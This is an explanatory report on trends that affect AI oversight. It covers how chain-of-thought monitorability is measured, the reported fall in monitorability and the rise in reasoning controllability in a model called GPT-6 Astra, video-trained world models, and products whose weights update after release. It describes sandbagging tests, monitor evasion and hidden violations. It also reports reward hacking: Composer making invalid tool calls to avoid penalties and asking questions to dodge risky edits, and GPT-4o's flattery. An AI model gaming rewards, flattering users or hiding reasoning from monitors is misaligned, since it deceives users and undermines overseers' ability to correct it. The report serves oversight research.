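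Multiplying a monitor's accuracy on cases with misbehavior by its accuracy on cases without it gives a score that can be compared across models that misbehave at different rates. If a monitor is right about 99% of each kind of case, the product is 0.98 however often the model misbehaves. The F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, would be 0.99 if half the cases involved misbehavior but only 0.66 if one in 100 did. F1 would therefore make a model that rarely misbehaves look harder to monitor.

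To mark the monitor's answers, the researchers need to know the truth without relying on the chain of thought. They use three kinds of test:

| Kind of test | Example | How the researchers know the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A multiple-choice question with a hint added | They compare the answers given with and without the hint |
| Process | A physics problem with three known routes to the solution | A correct answer almost certainly came by one of those routes |
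| Outcome | A coding task that nobody could complete honestly | If the code passes the tests, the model cheated |

Intervention tests are the hardest to mark, because a model may choose the hinted answer without having used the hint. Suppose it chooses that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 71\%$$

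of the hinted answers, and a monitor that flags 71% of them gets full marks for its true positive rate. The real share could be higher. A model that followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed among four options would produce the same rates, but the hint would account for 94% of its hinted answers. The monitor could then miss a quarter of the real cases without losing any marks. Guan and colleagues recommend tasks where the behaviour is rare without the intervention, which removes most of this leniency.

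OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a suite of 13 tests. Most of the reasoning models tested were fairly easy to monitor, and a monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low, however, on a set of moral dilemmas in which the model tended to side with the user.

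Guan and colleagues also checked that the suite would detect a real loss. They trained a model about the size of o4-mini with a reward for uninformative reasoning, and its score fell sharply. When they penalised another model only for mentioning three particular topics, its score fell on just one of the 13 tests. A developer with a smaller suite could easily have missed that drop.

### Results across reinforcement-learning runs

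Guan and colleagues applied the suite to successive checkpoints from two large RL runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, average monitorability rose at first and then stayed mostly level, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex Max run. Monitorability largely followed the length of the reasoning.

o3's scores fell on three of the simpler intervention tests, though its average does not show this. Two of them, GPQA and DAFT, add hints to multiple-choice questions, and scores probably fell because the model had started to reason less on those questions. The third tests for sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, by telling the model that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of dangerous weapons. By the end of the run this warning hardly affected the model's answers, so a monitor had almost nothing to detect, and the researchers suspect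 that the low score was mostly noise.

These runs are fairly good evidence that RL doesn't always make reasoning unreadable. But there were only two of them, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs might have a different effect. The link with length also suggests that a decline could begin if training rewards short reasoning, or if a model becomes able to do more reasoning without writing it down, because a monitor would then have less to read.

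Model size could have the same effect, because a larger model does more computation for each token it writes. OpenAI trained a family of models on the same RL tasks, after pretraining them with amounts of compute that varied a hundredfold. A small model that reasoned at length could often nearly match the ability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of ability a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the pattern.

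### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported a substantial decrease in monitorability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an updated version of the 2025 suite.

| What the monitor reads | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when reasoning is long |
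| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

The last row matters most in practice, because the monitors that OpenAI uses on its products read everything.

Most of the fall came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often too short to contain the evidence a monitor needed, and sometimes empty. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower on almost every test. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed on three tests. In the first, the model is told to do a harmful side task alongside ordinary work. In the second, it is given impossible coding tasks, and in the third, it has to make a diagnosis with some evidence missing.

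Astra was still harder to monitor on two other tests. One involves destructive actions, and the other adds a patient's own opinion to a request for a diagnosis. In both, the added information changed Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of it. These results are more worrying than the rest because making the model reason for longer would not fix them.

The improvement for monitors that read only actions and answers was partly real. In its final answers, Astra acknowledged using the patient's opinion or a hint more often than Sol did. On the test with a harmful side task, Astra scored higher because it hid the violation less well. On two other tests, the difference arose mainly because the monitor had misjudged Sol.

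OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. Low controllability is better for safety, because a model that can shape its reasoning at will could also make it look innocent. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own test and got 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes escaped detection in adversarial tests when told to, but that OpenAI saw no evidence that it could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

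This evidence does not show that Astra hides bad intentions in ordinary use. OpenAI released it partly because it did better than Sol on alignment tests. The Institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice, and it makes no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. The Institute could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

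### How far Astra can reason unseen

The Institute also measured a time horizon for mathematics problems that a model must answer without written reasoning. Astra's was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6. At the rate Ward and colleagues measured, a gain that large would take a little over three years. The Institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

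*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes an attempt to check this with most of Ward and colleagues' benchmarks. These were too easy, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. The fitted curve was so flat that success fell from 80% on one-minute tasks to 50% only at two and a half hours, which made the horizon almost meaningless. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the overly easy benchmarks gave 9 minutes instead. The researchers believe the true figure is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

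That range depends heavily on how many imaginary benchmarks they add. If the tasks start at two hours, a single added benchmark gives a horizon of 1.1 hours, and 20 give 16 minutes. The confidence interval for GPT-5.5's three minutes is also very wide, from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The scores on individual benchmarks are firmer evidence because they need no such assumptions:

| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
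|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks, and its average score across all 37 was 19.5 percentage points higher. Astra used a different prompt, which may account for some of the difference. Leaked mathematics problems are unlikely to explain the whole jump, because the gains covered so many kinds of task. Astra's low scores on number puzzles suggest that it still needs to write out its reasoning when a task requires many dependent steps.

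Adding a count from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points. The numbers contained nothing useful, but they gave the model more positions at which to compute. This makes the written text a less reliable guide to how much the model is computing. An ordinary transformer can use such positions for parallel work, so the result doesn't show whether Astra has an unusual design.

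### The dispute over the cause

Two days before the release, The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, a design also called recurrent depth. Its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report and replied with the factor-of-two comparison with GPT-4. He also said that monitorability was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

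OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability, and "fairly confident" that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. Unlike in earlier models, controllability increased during Astra's RL, and the increase correlated with the model's growing ability to work without written reasoning. RL is therefore a plausible explanation, although a correlation within one model can't show that RL was the cause. OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only controllability, so looping could still have contributed to the jump in unseen reasoning.

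Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). Looping adds computation before each token, as making an ordinary model deeper would, but it doesn't stop the model from writing out its reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) argues that a 32-layer model looped twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once.

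Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was not satisfied by Pachocki's figure, because it was consistent with a model whose depth OpenAI had set low but could easily increase. He asked whether OpenAI could run Astra at much greater depth, whether Astra's unseen reasoning was above the existing trend, and whether the design would make it natural to add many more loops later. The time-horizon results suggest that Astra's unseen reasoning is above the trend, but only OpenAI has the information needed to answer the other two questions.

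A factor of two may also matter more than it seems to. Experiments with open models suggest that increasing the number of layers 1.3 times doubles the time horizon without written reasoning. Doubling the layers would then multiply the horizon by

$$2^{\log 2 / \log 1.3} \approx 6.2$$

which is most of the difference the Institute found between Sol and Astra. This is only a rough check. The researchers have little confidence in the 1.3, repeated layers probably help less than new ones, and Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol. But the calculation does show that a modest change in depth could produce a large change in unseen reasoning, so his figure can't rule out looping as a cause. Geoffrey Irving, another researcher, reports that experts in circuit complexity told him a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low.

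The fall in monitorability is therefore much better established than its cause. To separate the explanations, OpenAI could report Astra's time horizon at several loop counts, or compare Astra with a model trained the same way but without loops. Redwood Research has asked companies to disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow.

Some critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026). Z.ai released its looped GLM-5.4 two months later,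 but its reported reason was performance, and there is no evidence that it was following OpenAI.

OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra that involve tools, and is looking for alternatives that read the model's internal activity. It also promised not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gave no number for the limit, so outsiders can't yet tell when a future model would cross it.

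### The October dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring a fragile opportunity. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the conflicting accounts of the dismissals.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the outside organisation it had invited to investigate an attack by its agents on the company Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove it. She said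 that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information and broke company policy. After they disputed this in an open letter, OpenAI's research leaders accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

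Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings about the loss of monitorability. Balesni said all three had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability, work that required daily contact with outsiders. The letter called on frontier companies not to make changes that further reduce monitorability while they still rely on it for safety. The researchers also denied tipping off The Information.

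These accounts don't settle why OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni, and they add little to the evidence about Astra's design. In September, the two had publicly said similar things to Pachocki about Astra's limited depth. They say they disagree with the company about how much more monitorability developers should be willing to lose.

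## World models trained on video and interaction

People can monitor a language model's reasoning because the model learned to write from human text. A model that learned mainly from video might be unable to express its plans in words. Developers can sell video-trained world models as separate products, use them to generate training environments for agents built on language models, or build general models on them. Only the last use would be a move away from human text as the main source of a general model's knowledge.

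### Predicting frames and predicting summaries

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that learns from video by predicting the next frame. In training, the system adds random noise to the frames of a recorded video, and the model learns to restore the originals. To predict a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and refines it in four passes. It can then predict further frames from its own output, but small errors can build up. Dreamer 4 therefore predicts the clean frame directly, which the team found keeps picture quality high over long sequences.

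Much of a picture isn't worth predicting. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, give the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. Their model belongs to the JEPA family (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. An encoder $E$ turns video into a summary made of numbers. The system hides parts of a clip $y$, leaving $x$, and a predictor $P$ has to supply the summary of the hidden parts. Training minimises

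$$\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

where $\bar{E}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and the loss covers only the hidden parts. Because the loss compares summaries, the model can leave out the grass. It could also get a perfect score by giving every video the same summary. To prevent that, training never adjusts $\bar{E}$ directly to make the prediction easier.

Dreamer 4 also compresses each frame before predicting it, but the compressed version must keep enough detail for a decoder to rebuild the picture. This helps oversight because a person can watch the future that the model predicts. V-JEPA 2 summarizes each frame as a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers at each position, or about 360,000 numbers, and someone would have to train a separate decoder to see what they depict. Even a watchable prediction shows only the predicted events, not the agent's reasons for acting.

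### From watching to planning

A video of a hand near a cup has many plausible continuations. Giving the model the direction in which the hand will move rules out most of them. Training a video model to take actions as input therefore requires surprisingly little additional data.

Assran and colleagues trained their encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and then froze it. They then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The predictor uses the current summary $z$ and a series of actions to predict a future summary. Each action is seven numbers that describe how the gripper moves, turns and opens.

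To plan, the system receives a photograph of the goal, with summary $z_g$, and looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to it:

$$a^*_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \lVert P(a_{1:T}; z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

The system tries a batch of random actions, keeps the best, tries more that resemble them, and repeats. The arm makes only the first move before the system takes a new picture and plans again. In one comparison, the search tried 80 candidates in each of ten rounds, or 800 for each move.

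The researchers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of its target, and it had the highest success rate of three systems at handling objects. Of the other two, Octo had learned to copy actions from over a million robot recordings, and the second planned with Nvidia's Cosmos, a frame predictor trained on 20 million hours of video. But the researchers ran only ten trials per task, and for picking up and placing an object they supplied two intermediate photographs and decided in advance when to switch between them.

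Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues found that labelling only 100 of those hours with the players' key presses and mouse movements gave 85% or 100% of the improvement from labelling all of them, depending on the measure of picture accuracy. In another test, the model received action labels only for the game's ordinary landscape. What it learned about the controls carried over to two strange-looking regions that it had seen only in unlabelled video, where it achieved 76–80% of the full improvement. Most web video has no action labels, so how far the approach could grow depends partly on how few it needs.

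The team then trained Dreamer 4 with RL. The model learned to predict rewards from a record of events in the human games, and it practised inside its own predictions without playing the real game. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long test games and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, which Google had pretrained on text and images with far more data and compute, made the pickaxe 11% of the time. The Gemma agent only imitated human play, so RL explains part of the gap, but Dreamer 4's video-trained network also did better than Gemma 3 when both only imitated. This is the best evidence so far that training on video can prepare a model better than training on text for some kinds of action.

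It is much weaker evidence about long-range planning. Dreamer 4 gives a reward $k$ steps away a weight of

$$0.997^k$$

and takes 20 steps a second. A reward 11.5 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away counts about 3%. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, or 24,000 steps, and at that distance the weight is practically zero. Dreamer 4 got there because the researchers gave it a fixed sequence of smaller tasks. People supplied the long plan, as they did for the robot arm.

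### What video leaves out

Predicting video, like predicting text, is imitation because the model learns to match recordings. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes JEPA as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning, but the model still has to predict recorded data. Later training can also resemble that of language models. A later revision of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this comparison for Dreamer 4, which is trained with RL after imitation. Dreamer 4 also includes a KL penalty that keeps its behaviour close to that of the human players.

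World models can be trained without human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the previous Dreamer learned to find diamonds entirely from its own play. Dreamer 4 therefore relies more on imitation than its predecessor did. Hafner and colleagues chose recorded data because it is often unsafe to let a partly trained robot practise in the physical world.

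Recordings of behaviour are a poorer guide to human concepts than writing is. If one man hands another his wallet, a novel or a court report would make clear whether this was a loan or a robbery and what each man thought he was doing. A model trained on video could predict the next few seconds of the scene without distinguishing the two. It would learn something about motives from longer clips, since a robbed man may shout for help, but it would have to infer them from what people do.

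V-JEPA 2 set a record at predicting what people in kitchen videos would do next, scoring 44% above the previous best model. Its pretraining used no language, even though nearly a third of the samples came from a collection of how-to videos. Training on soundtracks could supply some of the missing language. Google's newest world model generates spoken dialogue, so its training probably included a lot of speech.

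A world model can also learn by imitation and still serve an agent that doesn't imitate. Octo makes a move because human operators made similar ones, whereas the V-JEPA 2 planner makes a move because the predicted result resembles a photograph of the goal. The planner is a very small-scale version of the onlooker in Byrnes's ice-cream example, who queues only if he wants ice cream. If the robot arm knocked over a glass on the way, the planner would penalize the move only if that made the predicted scene look less like the goal. Text-trained models have learned from a great deal of writing about why people mind broken glasses, but this planner has had no comparable training.

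### Products and practice worlds

Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best-known frame predictors that a user can move around in. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a model that turns a written description into a scene and generates it at 24 frames a second in response to the user's movements. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced its successor on 27 October 2026, with sound and the ability to change a scene while it runs. Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. It became available to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). They get it as a separate product, and it does not change how Google trains its chatbot.

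Agents can also practise in these worlds. DeepMind's SIMA 2, an agent built on the Gemini language model, follows instructions in video games. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent could also act in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3 and improved there using only experience it had generated itself. Genie has no information about the agent's goal, so something else has to judge success. For SIMA 2, Gemini sets the tasks and provides the rewards. This is another example of RL applied to a language model trained on human text. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, citing Wikipedia, reports that the driverless-car company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to simulate driving.

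Generated worlds could supply far more settings than companies can build by hand, but they are poorly suited to some tasks, including the office work that developers now want models to practise, which requires exact numbers on a screen. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, clear text often appears only if the description of the world included it, and objects can change as a scene goes on.

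An agent trained in an inaccurate simulation can also be rewarded for a useless skill. Hafner and colleagues asked a person to complete 16 tasks inside several simulated versions of Minecraft. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's simulation but only five in Oasis, an earlier model. Building tasks failed in Oasis because large structures appeared after the player had placed only a few blocks. An agent that practised there could learn that a few blocks are enough to make a wall, and a scorer with access only to the simulation would reward it. This form of reward hacking is hard to prevent by improving the scorer, because the wall does exist in the simulation.

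When these systems need a plan with many steps, a language model usually writes it. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon, Google's leading language model, broke a task into steps and passed them as captions to Genie 4, which generated video of them. DeepMind calls "hybrid world models" of this kind a promising path. The company has both strong language models and strong video models, so its choice of a language model as the planner is reasonable evidence that language models are better at planning today.

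A similar problem affects the boldest claim for video models, made in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). Researchers gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, then judged the eight-second clip it produced. Veo 3 could do things nobody had specifically trained it for, such as tracing a route through a maze. But a language model rewrites each instruction before Veo receives it, and the researchers treated the two as one system. They acknowledge that for some tasks the solution probably came from the language model.

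| System | Role | Who or what supplies the longer plan |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Foundation of a robot-arm controller | Researchers, through goal photographs |
| Dreamer 4 | Foundation of a Minecraft player | Researchers, through a list of smaller tasks |
| Genie 3 | Product, and practice worlds for SIMA 2 | The user, or the agent |
| Genie 4 | Product, and experimental practice worlds for robots | The user, or Gemini |
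| SIMA 2 | Language-based agent that practises in generated worlds | Gemini, which it is built on |
| Veo 3 | Product | The user's prompt, after a language model rewrites it |

V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 show that an agent can be built on a model trained on video, but both agents are narrow. None of the six is a general model built primarily on video.

### What investors are paying for

AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta, is the clearest bet on a foundation other than language models. He told students in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence and presented JEPA as the alternative, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). The company raised $1.03 billion in March at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion. This was a very large first round, but Anthropic spent about as much on compute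 every month in the first half of 2026. In September, an AMI co-founder said the company was still doing research, and it had announced no product or timetable, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Okaz in *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*.

Other deals provide less evidence about what frontier AI will be built on. In September, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs, computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, for $8.2 billion in stock. World Labs sells Marble, which makes three-dimensional scenes that customers can download. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* reports that AMD wants to use the team's knowledge of models to guide its future chip designs. Odyssey, which develops models to simulate the physical world, raised €267 million in June from investors including Amazon (The Irish Times, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing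 models to simulate physical world*, 2026).

Funding totals for the sector will also become less informative as more companies adopt the "world model" label. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding" (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). Investment is evidence of what investors expect, and AMI does not yet have a product to compare with that expectation.

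### Thresholds

Hours of video, the obvious unit for this indicator, can mislead. One collection of YouTube videos made up about 92% of the hours available for V-JEPA 2 before filtering, but only 19% of the samples the model saw in training. Tokens are no better. Dreamer 4 divides each frame into 256 tokens and uses 20 frames a second, so a million hours at that rate would come to

$$10^6 \times 3{,}600 \times 20 \times 256 \approx 18 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

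This is close to the 22 trillion tokens used to pretrain K2-Horizon, but most of the video tokens would repeat the previous frame. Share of training compute is a fairer measure, and tests of the finished system are better still.

| Proposed threshold | What crossing it would mean | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a leading language model's RL rollouts take place in generated worlds | Practice has become much more varied, but text is still the foundation | No published figure |
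| Over half of a leading general model's pretraining compute goes to video and interaction | Human text is no longer the main material the model imitates | No known case, and developers don't publish the split |
| A leading general model's planning comes mainly from non-text training | The model's plans may not use human concepts or come with stated reasons | No known case |

A developer could test for the planning threshold by running two restricted versions of its system on the same long tasks. In the first, the language-trained part would plan without the world model. In the second, the video-trained part would plan without subgoals from people or a language model. The system would meet the threshold if the second version did better across many kinds of task. A result in a single game, such as Dreamer 4's victory over the Gemma agent, would not be enough.

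The compute threshold is the hardest for outsiders to check. Leading models such as Gemini already learn from images and video as well as text, so a developer could gradually shift training compute from text toward images and video without changing the product's name or conversational style.

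## Products whose weights change after release

A developer can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Most safety tests are designed for models that stay the same between releases, but the models behind a few products now change between releases. The indicator for this shift is the number of weight updates per month.

### A ladder of post-release learning

An AI product can learn from use in several ways, and some leave much more for a test before release to cover than others.

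Storing notes about a user doesn't change a model's weights. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, saves facts about a user as text and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. Testers can examine the same weights that people will use, but the notes also affect behaviour, so a test with an empty memory misses some of what the model will do.

With periodic retraining, the developer collects data on how people use the model, trains a new version on it and releases that version weeks or months later. The developer has time to test each version, but the results no longer apply to the product once the next version is released. GitHub's code-completion models may be an example. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says feedback from programmers drove their revisions, though that feedback may have guided GitHub's engineers without being used as training data.

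Developers who frequently update the weights for all users can replace a model before outside examiners finish testing it. Giving each customer separate weights multiplies the number of models to test, and the data used to train each one may be confidential. If weights change while an agent works, no test before release can examine the final weights, because they depend on what happens during the job.

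| Way of learning | Known products | Weight updates | What a test before release covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | ChatGPT's memory feature | None between versions | The weights, but not the notes |
| Periodic retraining | GPT-4o in ChatGPT; possibly GitHub Copilot's completion models | One every few months | Each version until the next |
| Frequent updates for all users | Cursor's Tab and Composer | Up to 480 a month for Tab and 144 for Composer | The starting weights |
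| Separate weights for each customer | Models retrained through Trajectory or Tinker | The customer decides | The shared base model |
| Weights that change during an agent's work | None known | Possibly many per task | The starting weights and the method of learning |

Cursor's figures are upper limits, calculated as if the company ran its fastest update cycle without a break for 30 days.

### GPT-4o's update of April 2025

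On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that one of several changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes had together weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery.

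OpenAI had tested the update. It did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Training a model on users' reactions can undermine user trials, because if people enjoy flattery, both the training ratings and the trial results will favour it.

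GPT-4o's flattery problem lasted only days because flattery is easy to see. OpenAI had also made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year, all under the same name.

### Cursor's live training

Cursor updates its models much more often. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and nothing for staying silent. If the user would accept with probability $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

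$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the rate rose because the model showed fewer ones they would have rejected.

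This kind of RL requires frequent releases because the update rule is correct only for actions taken by the model being updated. After each update, Cursor has to release the new model to users to get fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab in 2025. Most RL avoids the need for frequent releases by collecting new rollouts in simulated environments.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, which can edit files and run commands itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current checkpoint and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, runs automatic tests, and releases the new checkpoint if the tests show no significant decline. In a comparison on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code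 rose by 2.28%, while dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%.

These are modest gains, and the training leaves little time for testing. Testing each checkpoint for a week would cut the number of updates from 144 a month to about four. If Cursor compared each checkpoint only with the one before it, it could also miss a loss of 0.1 points per update, which would add up to 14 points in a month. Comparing every checkpoint with a fixed reference would reveal the loss.

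Composer also learned to game its reward in two ways. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool request, such as a badly formed command to read a file. The model began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies that contained edits was falling sharply when Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

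Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data or calculates the reward. They argue that hacks are also harder to get away with, because real users complain, and each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is a good argument about faults that users notice, but an edit with a hidden security hole may stay in the code as long as a sound one and so earn the same reward. Cursor found the clarifying questions because it happened to be monitoring the rate of edits.

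Other developers can copy the method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how to run a similar cycle for code suggestions with open-source software.

### Models retrained for one customer

Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, sells a service that retrains open models on feedback from a customer's work. According to Inc. Russia, its customers include Harvey, which uses the service to analyze contracts, and Rogo, which uses it to value businesses. Investors recently valued Trajectory at $300 million. Its founders compare their approach to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, but say theirs is much safer because people control the training.

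Tinker, from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines Lab, gives customers more control. It runs the hardware, while the customer's programmers choose the data and rewards and decide when to update the weights. It uses LoRA to train a small set of added weights, so many customers can share one base model. A customer could use either service once and then freeze the weights.

Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is similarly exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code may differ from everyone else's. Such versions would weaken their argument about bug reports, because a fault in a shared product can draw complaints from thousands of people, while a fault in one bank's model may affect a few dozen, who have no other version to compare it with.

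### Whether a frontier laboratory has done this

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Continual learning means adding new knowledge over time without losing the old. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned earlier, because the same weights store both.

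By late November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not announced a flagship model whose weights change continually. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because developers don't have to announce such updates.

The closest public claim concerns xAI's Grok 4.20, which entered public testing in February 2026. According to *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a blog post by the retailer Basenor, the model has a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that improves it every week from real-world use. AIgazine describes a weekly cycle of releasing the model, collecting feedback, learning from it and checking the result. Neither account establishes that the weights changed every week, since new instructions or better tools could also improve the product. xAI has not publicly confirmed weekly weight updates.

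xAI, now called SpaceXAI, owns Cursor, the best-documented example of live training. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor by July and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it. A frontier developer therefore has the software and staff to update a model several times a day, but there is no public evidence that it does so with Grok.

### Test-time training and SEAL

Some research systems go further than these products and adjust their weights for each problem, a method called test-time training. Akyürek and colleagues tried this on the ARC puzzles in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). Each puzzle comes with a few solved examples. The system hid one example at a time and trained a model to predict it from the others, adding rotated and reflected copies as extra training data. It then answered the puzzle and discarded the weight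 changes. A model with 8 billion weights reached 53% on the public validation set. The method needs examples with known answers, and because each puzzle starts from the same weights, the model doesn't carry what it learns from one puzzle to the next.

SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), makes lasting changes to a model's weights. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes its two training loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it, and is fine-tuned on those notes. The outer loop tests the updated model and uses RL to make it more likely to write the kinds of notes that helped. Without the passages in view, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights correctly answered about 33% of questions about them, and training on the original passages barely helped. SEAL's notes raised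 the score to 47%.

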